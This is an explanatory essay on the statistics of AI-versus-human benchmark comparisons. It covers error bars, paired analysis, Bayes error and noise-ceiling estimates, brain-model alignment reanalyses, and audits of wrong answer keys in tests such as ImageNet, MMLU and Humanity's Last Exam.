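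The human figure also appears to date from 2024. When XLANG revised the benchmark, it fixed more than 300 issues, including ambiguous instructions and unreliable scoring. If nobody retested people afterwards, the model and the people took somewhat different tests. This comparison can't show that GPT-5.4 was better than those people at using a computer, though it may well have been.

These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat every question as independent. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34.

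*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 1.3 points in our example were too small by that much, the correct value would be between 2.2 and 3.3 points.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same questions. According to *evalci* (2026), two scores from one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this source of noise.

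### Comparing the same items one by one

If the model and the people answer the same questions, a paired comparison is a better way to analyse the results. An unusually hard sample of questions lowers both scores, and looking at the difference on each question cancels out this shared effect. The lead depends only on the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong.

Take 1,000 shared questions, with the model right on 912 and the people's majority vote right on 900. The model's lead is always 12 questions, but its standard error depends on how many questions split the two sides:

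| Only the model right | Only the people right | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 79 | 1.3 points | 0.9 |
| 56 | 44 | 1.0 points | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.5 points | 2.3 |

The top row shows what to expect if the model's errors were unrelated to the people's, and pairing gains nothing there. In the bottom row, the model and the people mostly fail on the same questions. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur less than 4% of the time. The same two scores, 91.2% and 90.0%, can therefore be weak or fairly good evidence, and we need the answers to individual questions to tell which. We can't make this check if a benchmark publishes only the average human score.

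Miller recommends paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to people. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Averaging is harder with people because they remember their first answers.

The people are also a sample, and pairing doesn't remove the error that comes from choosing them. Suppose ten people each answer all 1,000 questions, and their scores have a standard deviation of four points. Another ten people from the same population would have a somewhat different average. The standard error from this source alone is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, which is again as large as the lead. Reducing this error requires more people rather than more questions.

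Having too few people is a bigger problem when there is no single correct answer, as when raters judge how offensive a tweet is. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models on such tasks. For many common metrics, even five to ten ratings per item were not enough to tell reliably which model was better, and many benchmarks have only three or five. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings on each of fewer items could work better.

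### The best of twenty runs

All these error bars are valid only if the researchers decided in advance which result to report. Suppose a team trains the same model 20 times and reports the best run, and the scores vary around 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run will score about 91.7%. If the human baseline is 90.0%, the team can report a lead of 1.7 points even though the model is exactly as good as the people.

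The size of this bonus depends on how much the runs differ on that test. Santhoshkumar's three identical training runs spanned 0.87 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about half a point, though three runs give only a rough estimate. With that standard deviation, the best of 20 runs would gain about one point. Versions saved during a single training run resemble each other, so picking the best of them gains less. Picking the best of 20 prompts or settings is also selection, and so is taking the top entry from a leaderboard, which is how the leads in the SuperGLUE table were calculated.

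Selecting the top scorer can overstate human ability as well. The best physician in the Microsoft study was right on 41% of cases, twice the average. But if all 21 physicians had been equally good and each had seen 36 cases, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%. Some of the best physician's advantage was probably luck, and that physician might do less well on new cases.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test it once on another. Nori and colleagues did this with the 56 most recent cases, which they kept hidden from the developers until the design was final. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest, so picking a lucky design does not explain its score.

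## When a score passes an estimated mathematical limit

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, but researchers almost never know its exact value and have to estimate it. When a model's error is below the estimate, it therefore matters how they made that estimate.

### Estimating the Bayes error from disagreement

In a task with two classes, each item has some probability c that its label is "yes". The best possible classifier gives the more likely label, so it is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller number over all items.

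Ishida and colleagues turn this into an estimate. They ask many people to label each item, let c be the share who chose one of the two classes, and calculate

estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c).

Suppose 40 of 50 people say that a photograph shows an animal, and the other ten say it shows an object. Then c is 0.8, and the photograph contributes 0.2 to the average. If the test designers picked its official label at random from those 50 answers, a classifier that said "animal" would have a one in five chance of being wrong. The method needs only the counts, not the photographs or a trained model. It doesn't apply to tests such as ImageNet, where many images have more than one right label.

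If c is exact, the estimate is correct on average. With a limited number of labellers, c is noisy and the estimate is generally biased, even if the noise averages out to zero. The bias comes from items near an even split. An item with a true c of 0.5 should contribute 0.5, but a sample of 50 people will seldom divide exactly 25 to 25. Whether it divides 28 to 22 or 22 to 28, the smaller share is 0.44, so errors in both directions lower the result. On average, such an item contributes about 0.44. An item with a true c of 0.8 has almost no bias, because the majority of 50 people will hardly ever be on the wrong side. With only one labeller per item, the smaller share is always zero, so the estimate is zero too.

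Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if we know which class is truly more likely for each item. The estimate is then the average share of labellers who chose the other class. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that without this knowledge, the bias can only make the error limit look lower than it is. That makes the limit harder to pass, so a shortage of labellers can't explain why a model passed it.

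### The Vision Transformer that beat the estimate

CIFAR-10 is an image test with 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog, ship and truck. CIFAR-10H adds labels from about 50 people for each photograph. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. They estimated the Bayes error from the CIFAR-10H labels and compared it with the error rates of four image classifiers. The best classifier, a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimate in all four tasks. Its error rate in the animal task was 0.05%, or five photographs in 10,000.

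The researchers first suspected overfitting to the test set. About 3% of the test photographs have duplicates or near-duplicates among the training images, so a model could get them right from memory. They tried ciFAIR-10, which replaces the duplicates with other images, and the error rose slightly. They then tried CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs chosen to resemble the originals, and the error rose much more. Some of this increase may be due to overfitting, although the new photographs may also just be harder. But even on CIFAR-10.1 the error was below the estimated limit, so overfitting wasn't enough to explain the result.

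Their explanation was that the limit and the score came from different labels. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for each class name, shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the wrong ones. The official labels therefore come from searches that returned full-size photographs. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes.

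A photograph found by searching for "bird" might be mistaken for a plane when shrunk to 32 pixels across, but its official label is still "bird". If 40 of 50 people call the shrunken version an animal, it contributes 0.2 to the estimated Bayes error, even though a model may be able to match the official label every time.

To make the comparison fair, Ishida and colleagues drew a new label for each photograph at random from the CIFAR-10H answers and scored the models again, repeating this 20 times. With these labels, the Vision Transformer's error was about equal to the estimated limit or slightly above it.

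This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the excess would have disappeared whatever had caused it. Whatever a model answers for the bird photograph, its chance of missing a randomly drawn label is either 0.2 or 0.8. As Ishida and colleagues point out, no model scored this way can get below the estimate except by the luck of the draw. The rescoring does show that the model came close to the limit, which means it nearly always chose the majority label. The main evidence for the explanation is that the two labelling procedures are known to differ and that overfitting does not account for the excess. Asking people to label the full-size photographs would have been a more direct test.

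The Vision Transformer and the people were both given only the shrunken photographs, yet the model matched the official labels more often than the people's disagreement suggested was possible. The small pictures apparently contain more information than people can extract. The share of people who choose a class measures how unsure people are, while the Bayes error depends on how uncertain the class remains given all the information in the picture. The two can differ even when people and models are given the same pictures.

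Ishida and colleagues also collected about 67 labels for each of the 10,000 test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes, shoes and bags. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-18, to separate shirts, dresses, coats and similar garments from everything else, and tested it on labels drawn from those they had collected. Its error was 3.852%, against an estimated Bayes error of 3.478%. If the estimate is right, a better model could reduce the error on these labels by at most about 0.37 percentage points. As with CIFAR-10, and for the same reason, this doesn't show how much a model could improve on the original labels.

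### Correcting for hesitant labellers

Ushio and colleagues tried to correct the limit so that it would apply to the official labels. An obvious idea is calibration, which means adjusting the shares until they match actual frequencies. After calibration, 80% of the photographs with an adjusted share of 0.8 should have the official label "animal".

Even perfectly calibrated shares can give a badly wrong limit. Suppose a test has equal numbers of animal and object photographs, all of them unmistakable, so the Bayes error is zero. If every photograph is given an animal share of 0.5, the shares are perfectly calibrated because half of the photographs show animals, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%.

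A calibrated limit can be wrong because calibration is a property of groups of items, while the Bayes error depends on each item separately. Grouping clear pictures of animals with clear pictures of objects adds uncertainty that isn't in the pictures. With enough data, this mistake can only make the estimated Bayes error too high, so a model can pass a calibrated limit even if nothing is wrong with the model or its score.

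Their solution is a particular method called isotonic calibration. It sorts the items by the share of people who said yes, then looks for the sequence of values that never decreases along this order and is as close as possible to the official labels (in squared error). Where the official labels are out of order, the method averages them. Here is a small example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
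|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who said yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Official label (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value after isotonic calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The raw shares give an estimated Bayes error of 22.5%, and the calibrated values give 16.7%. If items 3 and 4 had the opposite official labels, the order would be perfect and the estimate would drop to zero. (Six items are far too few in practice. The guarantee is that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of items grows.)

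Isotonic calibration thus corrects for people being much less sure than the pictures warrant, as long as they are less sure in a consistent way. The guarantee assumes that the shares put the items in the right order, so that an item with a higher share is more likely to have the label "yes". Ushio and colleagues extend it to shares with some random noise, though the possible error is then larger. The guarantee doesn't cover systematic confusion. If most people mistake one kind of animal for an object, those photographs end up in the wrong part of the order, and the estimated limit can again be too high.

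On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected shares made the limit much too high, and isotonic calibration gave far more plausible values. Nobody knows the true Bayes error of these tests, so Ushio and colleagues also added known amounts of label noise and checked whether each method's estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration ranked in the top three of ten methods on five of six datasets. By contrast, a method that sorts the shares into 25 bins gave a limit on Fashion-MNIST well above the error an actual classifier achieved, which can't be right.

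A limit also applies only to predictions made from the information used to estimate it. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate the lowest possible error rate in predicting which papers ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepts. Their estimate for 2023 was 8.0%. A program that read the papers as well as the scores could have a lower error rate, because its limit would be different.

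### Noise ceilings for continuous measurements

Many references are measurements on a continuous scale, such as the activity at one point in the brain while someone reads a sentence. The usual score is then the correlation between the model's predictions and the measurements. Noise in the measurements keeps even a perfect model from reaching 1, and researchers call the highest expected correlation the noise ceiling.

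Suppose the true responses to different sentences have a variance of 64, and the scanner adds unrelated noise with a variance of 36. The measurements then have a variance of 100. Their reliability is the share of the variance that is real, here 0.64, and it equals the expected correlation between two independent repeats of the measurement. A perfect model predicts the true responses. Its covariance with the measurements is 64, and dividing by the two standard deviations, 8 and 10, gives a correlation of 0.8. In general,

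noise ceiling = √reliability.

Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, derive the ceiling from these two variances and compare several ways to estimate them. (fMRI measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.)

As with agreement between annotators, the ceiling of 0.8 is higher than the correlation of 0.64 between repeats, because both repeats contain noise and the perfect model's predictions don't. Researchers don't all define the ceiling the same way. Walters, King and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, take the square root of the correlation between scanning sessions. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* uses the correlation between two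 halves of the data, corrected for the smaller amount of data in each half, without taking a root. In our example, that ceiling would be 0.64, and a perfect model would score 125% of it.

The ceiling is lower when the predictions themselves come from noisy measurements. For example, *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* predicts activity in one part of the brain from activity in another. In such cases, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If these are 0.64 and 0.81, the ceiling is 0.72.

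All of these formulas assume that the model can't predict the noise. If the training data contains some of the same noise as the test measurements, a model can learn it and score above the ceiling, just as it can when discrete labels in the two sets share errors.

### Do language models explain the brain?

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) found that the best language models explained nearly all the brain activity that any model could. The researchers gave 43 models the same texts that people had read or heard in three earlier experiments. For each recording site in the brain's language areas, they used 80% of the material to fit a formula that predicts the brain recording from the model's internal activity, then tested the formula on the other 20%. The score was the correlation between predictions and recordings, divided by the noise ceiling, an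 estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, scored close to 100% on two of the three datasets and 32% on the third.

These percentages are easy to misread because the ceilings were low: 0.32 for people reading short passages, 0.17 for single sentences and 0.20 for spoken stories. A score of 100% on the passages therefore means a correlation of about 0.32, which explains about 10% of the variance in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues also estimated the ceilings differently from the formula above, by measuring how well other people's recordings predict one person's and extrapolating to infinitely many other people. In principle, a model could pass such a ceiling by capturing something specific to one person's brain.

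Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. They concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found a problem with how the original study had separated training from test material. (Idan Blank is an author of both papers.) In the passage experiments, people read three or four sentences on one topic before moving to another passage. The original study split the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up on both sides. Brain recordings taken a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A formula can therefore do well on a test sentence just by reproducing the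 activity recorded for neighbouring sentences.

To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that uses no language. It represents sentences as similar if they are close together in the same passage, and as unrelated if they come from different passages. With random splits, it predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL in both passage experiments, and it accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues found that it also did about as well as GPT2-XL or better with the original study's fitting method. By the original measure, then, this model would also have explained roughly all the explainable activity on the passages.

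The remedy is to put each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The model without language then scores zero by design, while GPT2-XL's score falls but stays above zero. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of this remaining score simpler features could explain. They used the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and, for each word, a list of numbers that stays the same in every context. Together, these features accounted for about 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. GPT2-XL's ability to interpret words in context, its main difference from older models, added little on these data.

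Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to more models. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the link between predicting the next word well and predicting brain activity well among models that take context into account was no longer statistically significant in any of the three datasets. The link appeared only when they included older models with fixed word representations, which are worse at both.

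The reanalysis has limits too. Sentences in the same passage share a topic, so the model without language probably picks up some real responses to meaning along with the noise. The datasets are also small, which puts large models at a disadvantage. Hadidi and colleagues restrict their conclusions to these three datasets and note that studies with more data often do find a link between next-word prediction and brain activity. They also reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found that only one had used the flawed split.

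Language models do predict brain activity on better data. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that they did so for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but that next-word prediction didn't explain which layers of the models (their successive processing stages) matched the brain best. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* notes that the middle layers usually match the brain best, even though the last layers are best at predicting the next word. The 2021 scores near the ceiling therefore don't settle whether the brain works by prediction.

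### Which assumption to test first

The first check is whether the limit and the score refer to the same labels or measurements, made by the same process from the same information. Reading how each dataset was made is often enough to tell. If they don't match, as with CIFAR-10, the model hasn't passed the limit that applies to its score, and there may be nothing more to explain. For a noise ceiling, this check includes whether the researchers took the square root.

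If they do match, the next assumption to test is that the training data contain no information about the errors or noise in the test data. Two good tests are to hold out whole passages, patients or recording sessions, and to build a model with no access to the content, as Feghhi and colleagues did. If that model also gets close to the limit, a high score is poor evidence of skill. A fresh test set is also worth having, but it takes more work, and in the CIFAR-10 case it did not address the main cause.

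## Auditing the reference for wrong labels

Checking only the items on which a model and the answer key disagree can raise the model's score but not lower it. This is the obvious way to check the key when a model scores suspiciously well. There are usually few such items, and a specialist can settle each one. The model may gain a mark where the key is wrong, but if both have the same wrong answer, nobody looks at the item and the model keeps its mark.

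### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. The key is wrong on 50 and the model on 80, including 40 that both get wrong:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 910 | 10 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 40 |

The model matches the key on 950 of 1,000 items, so it scores 95%. An auditor re-examines the 50 disagreements, finds the model was right on ten, and corrects those labels. The score rises to 96%. But the model's true accuracy is 92%, so the corrections increased the score's error from three points to four.

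Even though the auditor made no mistakes, the corrected score still counts every shared error as a correct answer, so it is too high by exactly the proportion of items on which the model and the key share an error. If their errors were independent, they would share about 50 × 80/1,000 = 4 errors, and the same audit would give 92.4%, which is only 0.4 points too high. The auditor can't tell which situation applies by checking the disagreements. The auditor would also overestimate the key's accuracy, because finding only ten wrong labels suggests 99% when the true figure is 95%.

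Wrong labels left in the key can make a model look better than a person who is more accurate. Suppose a person answers 94% of the items correctly, and their errors are unrelated to those of the key or the model. Against the corrected key, this person matches 94% of the 960 right labels and 6% of the 40 labels that are still wrong, and so scores 90.5%. The model appears 5.5 points better than the person, although it is really two points worse.

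Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis, or discrepancy analysis. When a new test and an imperfect older one disagree about a patient, researchers use a third test, the resolver, to decide between them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says that experts generally advise against the method because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a guide for microbiology laboratories, uses it to illustrate the bias that can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some patients.

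*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against the same imperfect reference. The estimated difference between the tests was seriously wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. A comparison between a model and people can easily meet that condition. A model trained on labels from the annotators who also produced the reference may have learned their mistakes, while the people in the human baseline never saw those labels.

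### Drawing the sample and judging it blind

The remedy is to check some of the agreements too, and to choose them at random. The auditor can still check every disagreement, as long as the calculation takes the different sampling rates into account. In the example, an auditor might check all 50 disagreements and 200 of the 950 agreements:

| | Items in the test | Items checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in the test |
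|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreements | 950 | 200 | 8 | 38 |

The key is wrong on an estimated 48 items, so the reference accuracy, r, is about 95.2%. The model is right on an estimated 912 of the items where it agrees with the key and on ten of those where it disagrees, so its true accuracy is about 92.2%.

Finding eight wrong labels in a sample of 200 agreements gives a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 7.7% for the error rate among all the agreements, using Wilson's method, which suits small counts. That is between 19 and 73 wrong labels, so r lies between 91.7% and 97.1%, and the model's true accuracy between 88.7% and 94.1%. This rules out the 96% accuracy that came from checking the disagreements alone, but the interval is too wide to confirm a lead of a point or two over people. On a much larger test with the same error rates, the auditor would need to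 check more than 1,300 agreements to narrow the interval to one point either way.

The auditor should choose the sample before looking at any results. The auditors of *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models cope with misleading context, drew 150 of its 959 items from five categories, using a fixed computer procedure that did not depend on the models' answers. All but one passed. However, the auditors assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design, so the audit is evidence that the items were well constructed but can't be used to estimate how many of the answers are true.

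Skipping the items on which the original annotators agreed saves effort but can miss wrong labels. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how many agreed labels could be due to chance. It assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. Suppose two people label 1,000 yes-or-no items and agree on 900. The 100 disagreements are all on hard items, and the two people will have agreed by chance on a similar number. With 95% confidence, up to 13.8% of the agreed labels are chance agreements. Some of these labels will be right, but they are no more reliable than guesses. Unanimity among more people is better evidence. If five people label the 1,000 items and all agree on 660, the limit is 5%.

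The next step is adjudication, in which people decide the right answer without knowing which answer came from the reference and which from the model. Adjudicators who know the sources may defer to the official answer or to an impressive new model. When the model and the reference agree, there is only one answer to show, which reveals the agreement. To avoid this, auditors can have adjudicators work out their own answer before seeing any others, or add a plausible alternative to every agreed answer so that all the items look alike.

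Adjudicators also need an advantage over the original annotators, such as more time, better sources or specialist training, or they may repeat the same mistakes. Some disputed items have several acceptable answers or none, and adjudicators should be allowed to say so. The auditor can then report the score twice, once without those items and once accepting any acceptable answer.

The last step is to rescore the model and the people on the same audited items with the same weights. Comparing the model's corrected score with a human baseline from the old key would bring label errors back into the comparison.

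### How many labels are wrong

The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program first flagged items for which a trained classifier strongly favoured a different label. Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they judged only a sample. On average across the collections, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

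Those figures are minimums because the workers saw only items that the program had flagged. To find out what it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review flagged and unflagged images from ImageNet, chosen at random within each class. For each image, the experts could choose the given label, the classifier's best alternative, both or neither. They rejected the original label for 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all the images were unflagged, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to about 20%.

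Many of these errors are not simple mistakes, though. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly fitted the alternative label instead. Another 9.1% fitted both labels, as a photograph of two objects might, and 3.7% fitted neither.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on the whole ImageNet test, but it changed the ranking dramatically on the images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, because a model that matches the wrong label on an image can't also match the right one. But the result shows that NASNet shared more errors with the original labels than the other models did. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, or that developers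 have chosen designs over the years that happen to fit those mistakes.

This could matter more on a test with more wrong labels. In the ImageNet test, only 2.9% of images had a wrong label and a clear correction, not counting images whose right label the workers could not settle. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

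For language models, the closest equivalent is MMLU-Redux, a re-checked sample of MMLU, which is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) re-checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, including questions that models had got "right", and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. With 5,700 questions, the sampling error is about 0.6 points either way. The error rate varies widely between subjects, and in virology 57% of the sampled questions had errors. Some of the errors are unclear questions rather than wrong answers, so 6.49% is not exactly the share of wrong keys.

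In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) wanted tests so clean that any remaining error would come from the model. They called these "platinum" benchmarks. They ran several leading models on questions from 15 existing tests, inspected the questions that any of the models had apparently got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The best models still failed some elementary arithmetic problems on the cleaned tests.

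Platinum benchmarks use discrepant analysis with several models instead of one, which makes it safer. A wrong label goes unnoticed only if every model gives that same wrong answer. This should be rare when the label is a typing error in an arithmetic problem, unless the models have seen the label in training. It is more likely when the label repeats a popular misconception. Platinum benchmarks are therefore good for finding a model's remaining failures but less reliable for proving that it has none.

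### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists, and its selection process favoured questions with wrong answer keys. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question went on to human review only if several leading language models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance). About 13,000 of the more than 70,000 submitted questions passed this filter.

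Humanity's Last Exam sent submitted questions to human reviewers only if AI models failed to answer them correctly. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys and the models matched none of them, all 3,500 would be among the 13,000 that passed, for an error rate of about 27%. The reviewers then had to catch the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

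Later audits found many errors, though the auditors chose questions differently and defined errors differently. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed the 99 physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. It found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, but this rate may not apply to the other physics questions.

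The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts examined the question, answer and explanation for all 2,500 items, and several language models attempted each one eight times. A second group of experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 items without changes, revised 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the items were valid.

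Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so it doesn't follow that only 668 keys were right. The models' results allow a rough estimate of how many of the changes did affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on text-only items with a revised question or answer, and 9.95 points on all text-only items. If its results on the other items stayed about the same, the revised ones made up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of text-only items. Most other models' results give a similar figure. If all of those revised items originally had wrong keys and the rest had right ones, a perfect model would have scored about 74% on the original test.

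That figure could be too high or too low. Some of the revisions only fixed notation or clarified a question whose answer was already right, while some of the 689 uncertain items may have uncorrected wrong keys. The 30- to 40-point gains on revised items don't prove that the models had been right before, since a revised question may also be easier to understand. A score well above 74% on the original test would still be a reason to look for shared errors or leaked answers.

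Before the revision, the models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the items that Zhai and colleagues later changed. Some of these matches must be on items with minor faults, and others may be shared errors. But most of the faults lowered the models' scores, as expected on a test built from questions that models failed. Wrong labels are therefore less likely to explain why a model beats a human baseline on a test like this than on one whose labels resemble the model's training data.

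The test's makers have responded with new versions. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, updated in September 2026, as a set to move to when models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" on the original. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as half reasoning and half knowledge. Scores on these versions are not directly comparable. HLE-Rolling, for instance, has replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a model's score could fall even though the answer key has improved.

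### Can language models audit the key?

Specialists are expensive, so auditors increasingly use language models to find suspicious labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had several models relabel four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. The more confident the models were in a different answer, the more likely the original label was wrong. The researchers estimated error rates between 6% and 21%, and correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance considerably.

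One objection to auditing labels with a model is that it can bias the reference toward the model's own errors. A model that is confidently wrong will flag a correct label, and if it also makes the final decision, its wrong answer replaces that label. Every model that makes the same mistake then scores higher. Even if the auditing model only flags labels, it won't flag wrong labels that match its own errors.

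The first part of the objection is easy to answer if people make the final decision and sometimes disagree with the model. The crowdworkers who checked the flags for Northcutt and colleagues rejected about half of them, so they weren't just approving what the program suggested. Zhai and colleagues used agreement between models to decide which items to recheck, and explicitly did not treat it as proof that an answer was right. But their procedure was not fully blind. The models that proposed corrections saw earlier model answers alongside the official one, so a popular wrong answer could have influenced the proposals.

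*HLE-Verified* has many contributors who work on Qwen, a family of language models, and it tested one of those models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That model gained 34.3 points on the revised items, compared with an average of 34.4 for the seven models with published results. If the revisions had favoured Qwen's own answers, it should have gained more than the others.

Another safeguard is to use models from several developers. Artificial Analysis grades legal work with three models from different companies. It checked whether each favoured models from its own family and found minimal bias. Those models were grading answers rather than auditing a key, but favouritism is a concern in both tasks. Using several developers' models doesn't help with errors that all the models share, perhaps from training on the same web pages.

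Only a random sample of unflagged items can reveal the wrong labels that an AI-assisted audit misses, and Northcutt and colleagues' second review shows how many more errors such a sample can find. Without one, the audit establishes only a minimum number of wrong labels, and the models' corrected scores may still be too high.

That minimum can be very useful. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in this advanced mathematics test, and it promised a thorough human review. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the old test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so even a carefully made test can have errors in its answer key. Tests that grade answers by running software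 can be wrong too, as OpenAI found when it audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

### When the reference is an example of good work

In some tasks, the reference is one good answer among many. A sentence has many correct translations, and a translation benchmark usually provides only one or two, written by people. Such a reference can be better or worse than a machine's translation, but it makes little sense to call it right or wrong.

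Evaluators can have people rate both the model's output and the reference to find out which is better. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which raters often score the human reference alongside the competing systems. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reported that a Facebook system scored higher than the human reference for translation from English to German. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that raters again placed machine translations above the human one for some of the 11 language pairs.

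Whether a machine translation scores above the human reference depends on the raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate translations from the 2020 competition. The professionals saw the whole document and marked individual errors. They clearly preferred the human translations, while the original raters had often ranked machine translations as high or higher. A rating above the human reference may therefore mean that the machine translates better, that the reference translator did poor work, or that the raters missed errors a professional would notice.

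A similarity score doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The classic example is BLEU, which counts the words and short runs of words that a translation shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the report came out." A translation that changes only "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is wrong, but it shares nine of its ten words with the reference. "On Tuesday, following publication of the report, the minister stepped down" is correct, but it shares only six of its 11 words. The difference is larger for pairs of neighbouring words, where the wrong translation shares seven of its nine pairs and the correct one shares three of its ten.

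By this measure, the reference is perfect by definition, so nothing can score higher than an exact copy of it. Each improvement a machine makes on the reference may lower its score. The score measures closeness to one translator's choices, which is a reasonable guide to quality as long as the machine is much worse than the translator. As the machine gets better, a larger share of the remaining differences are matters of style, or places where the machine is right and the translator is wrong.

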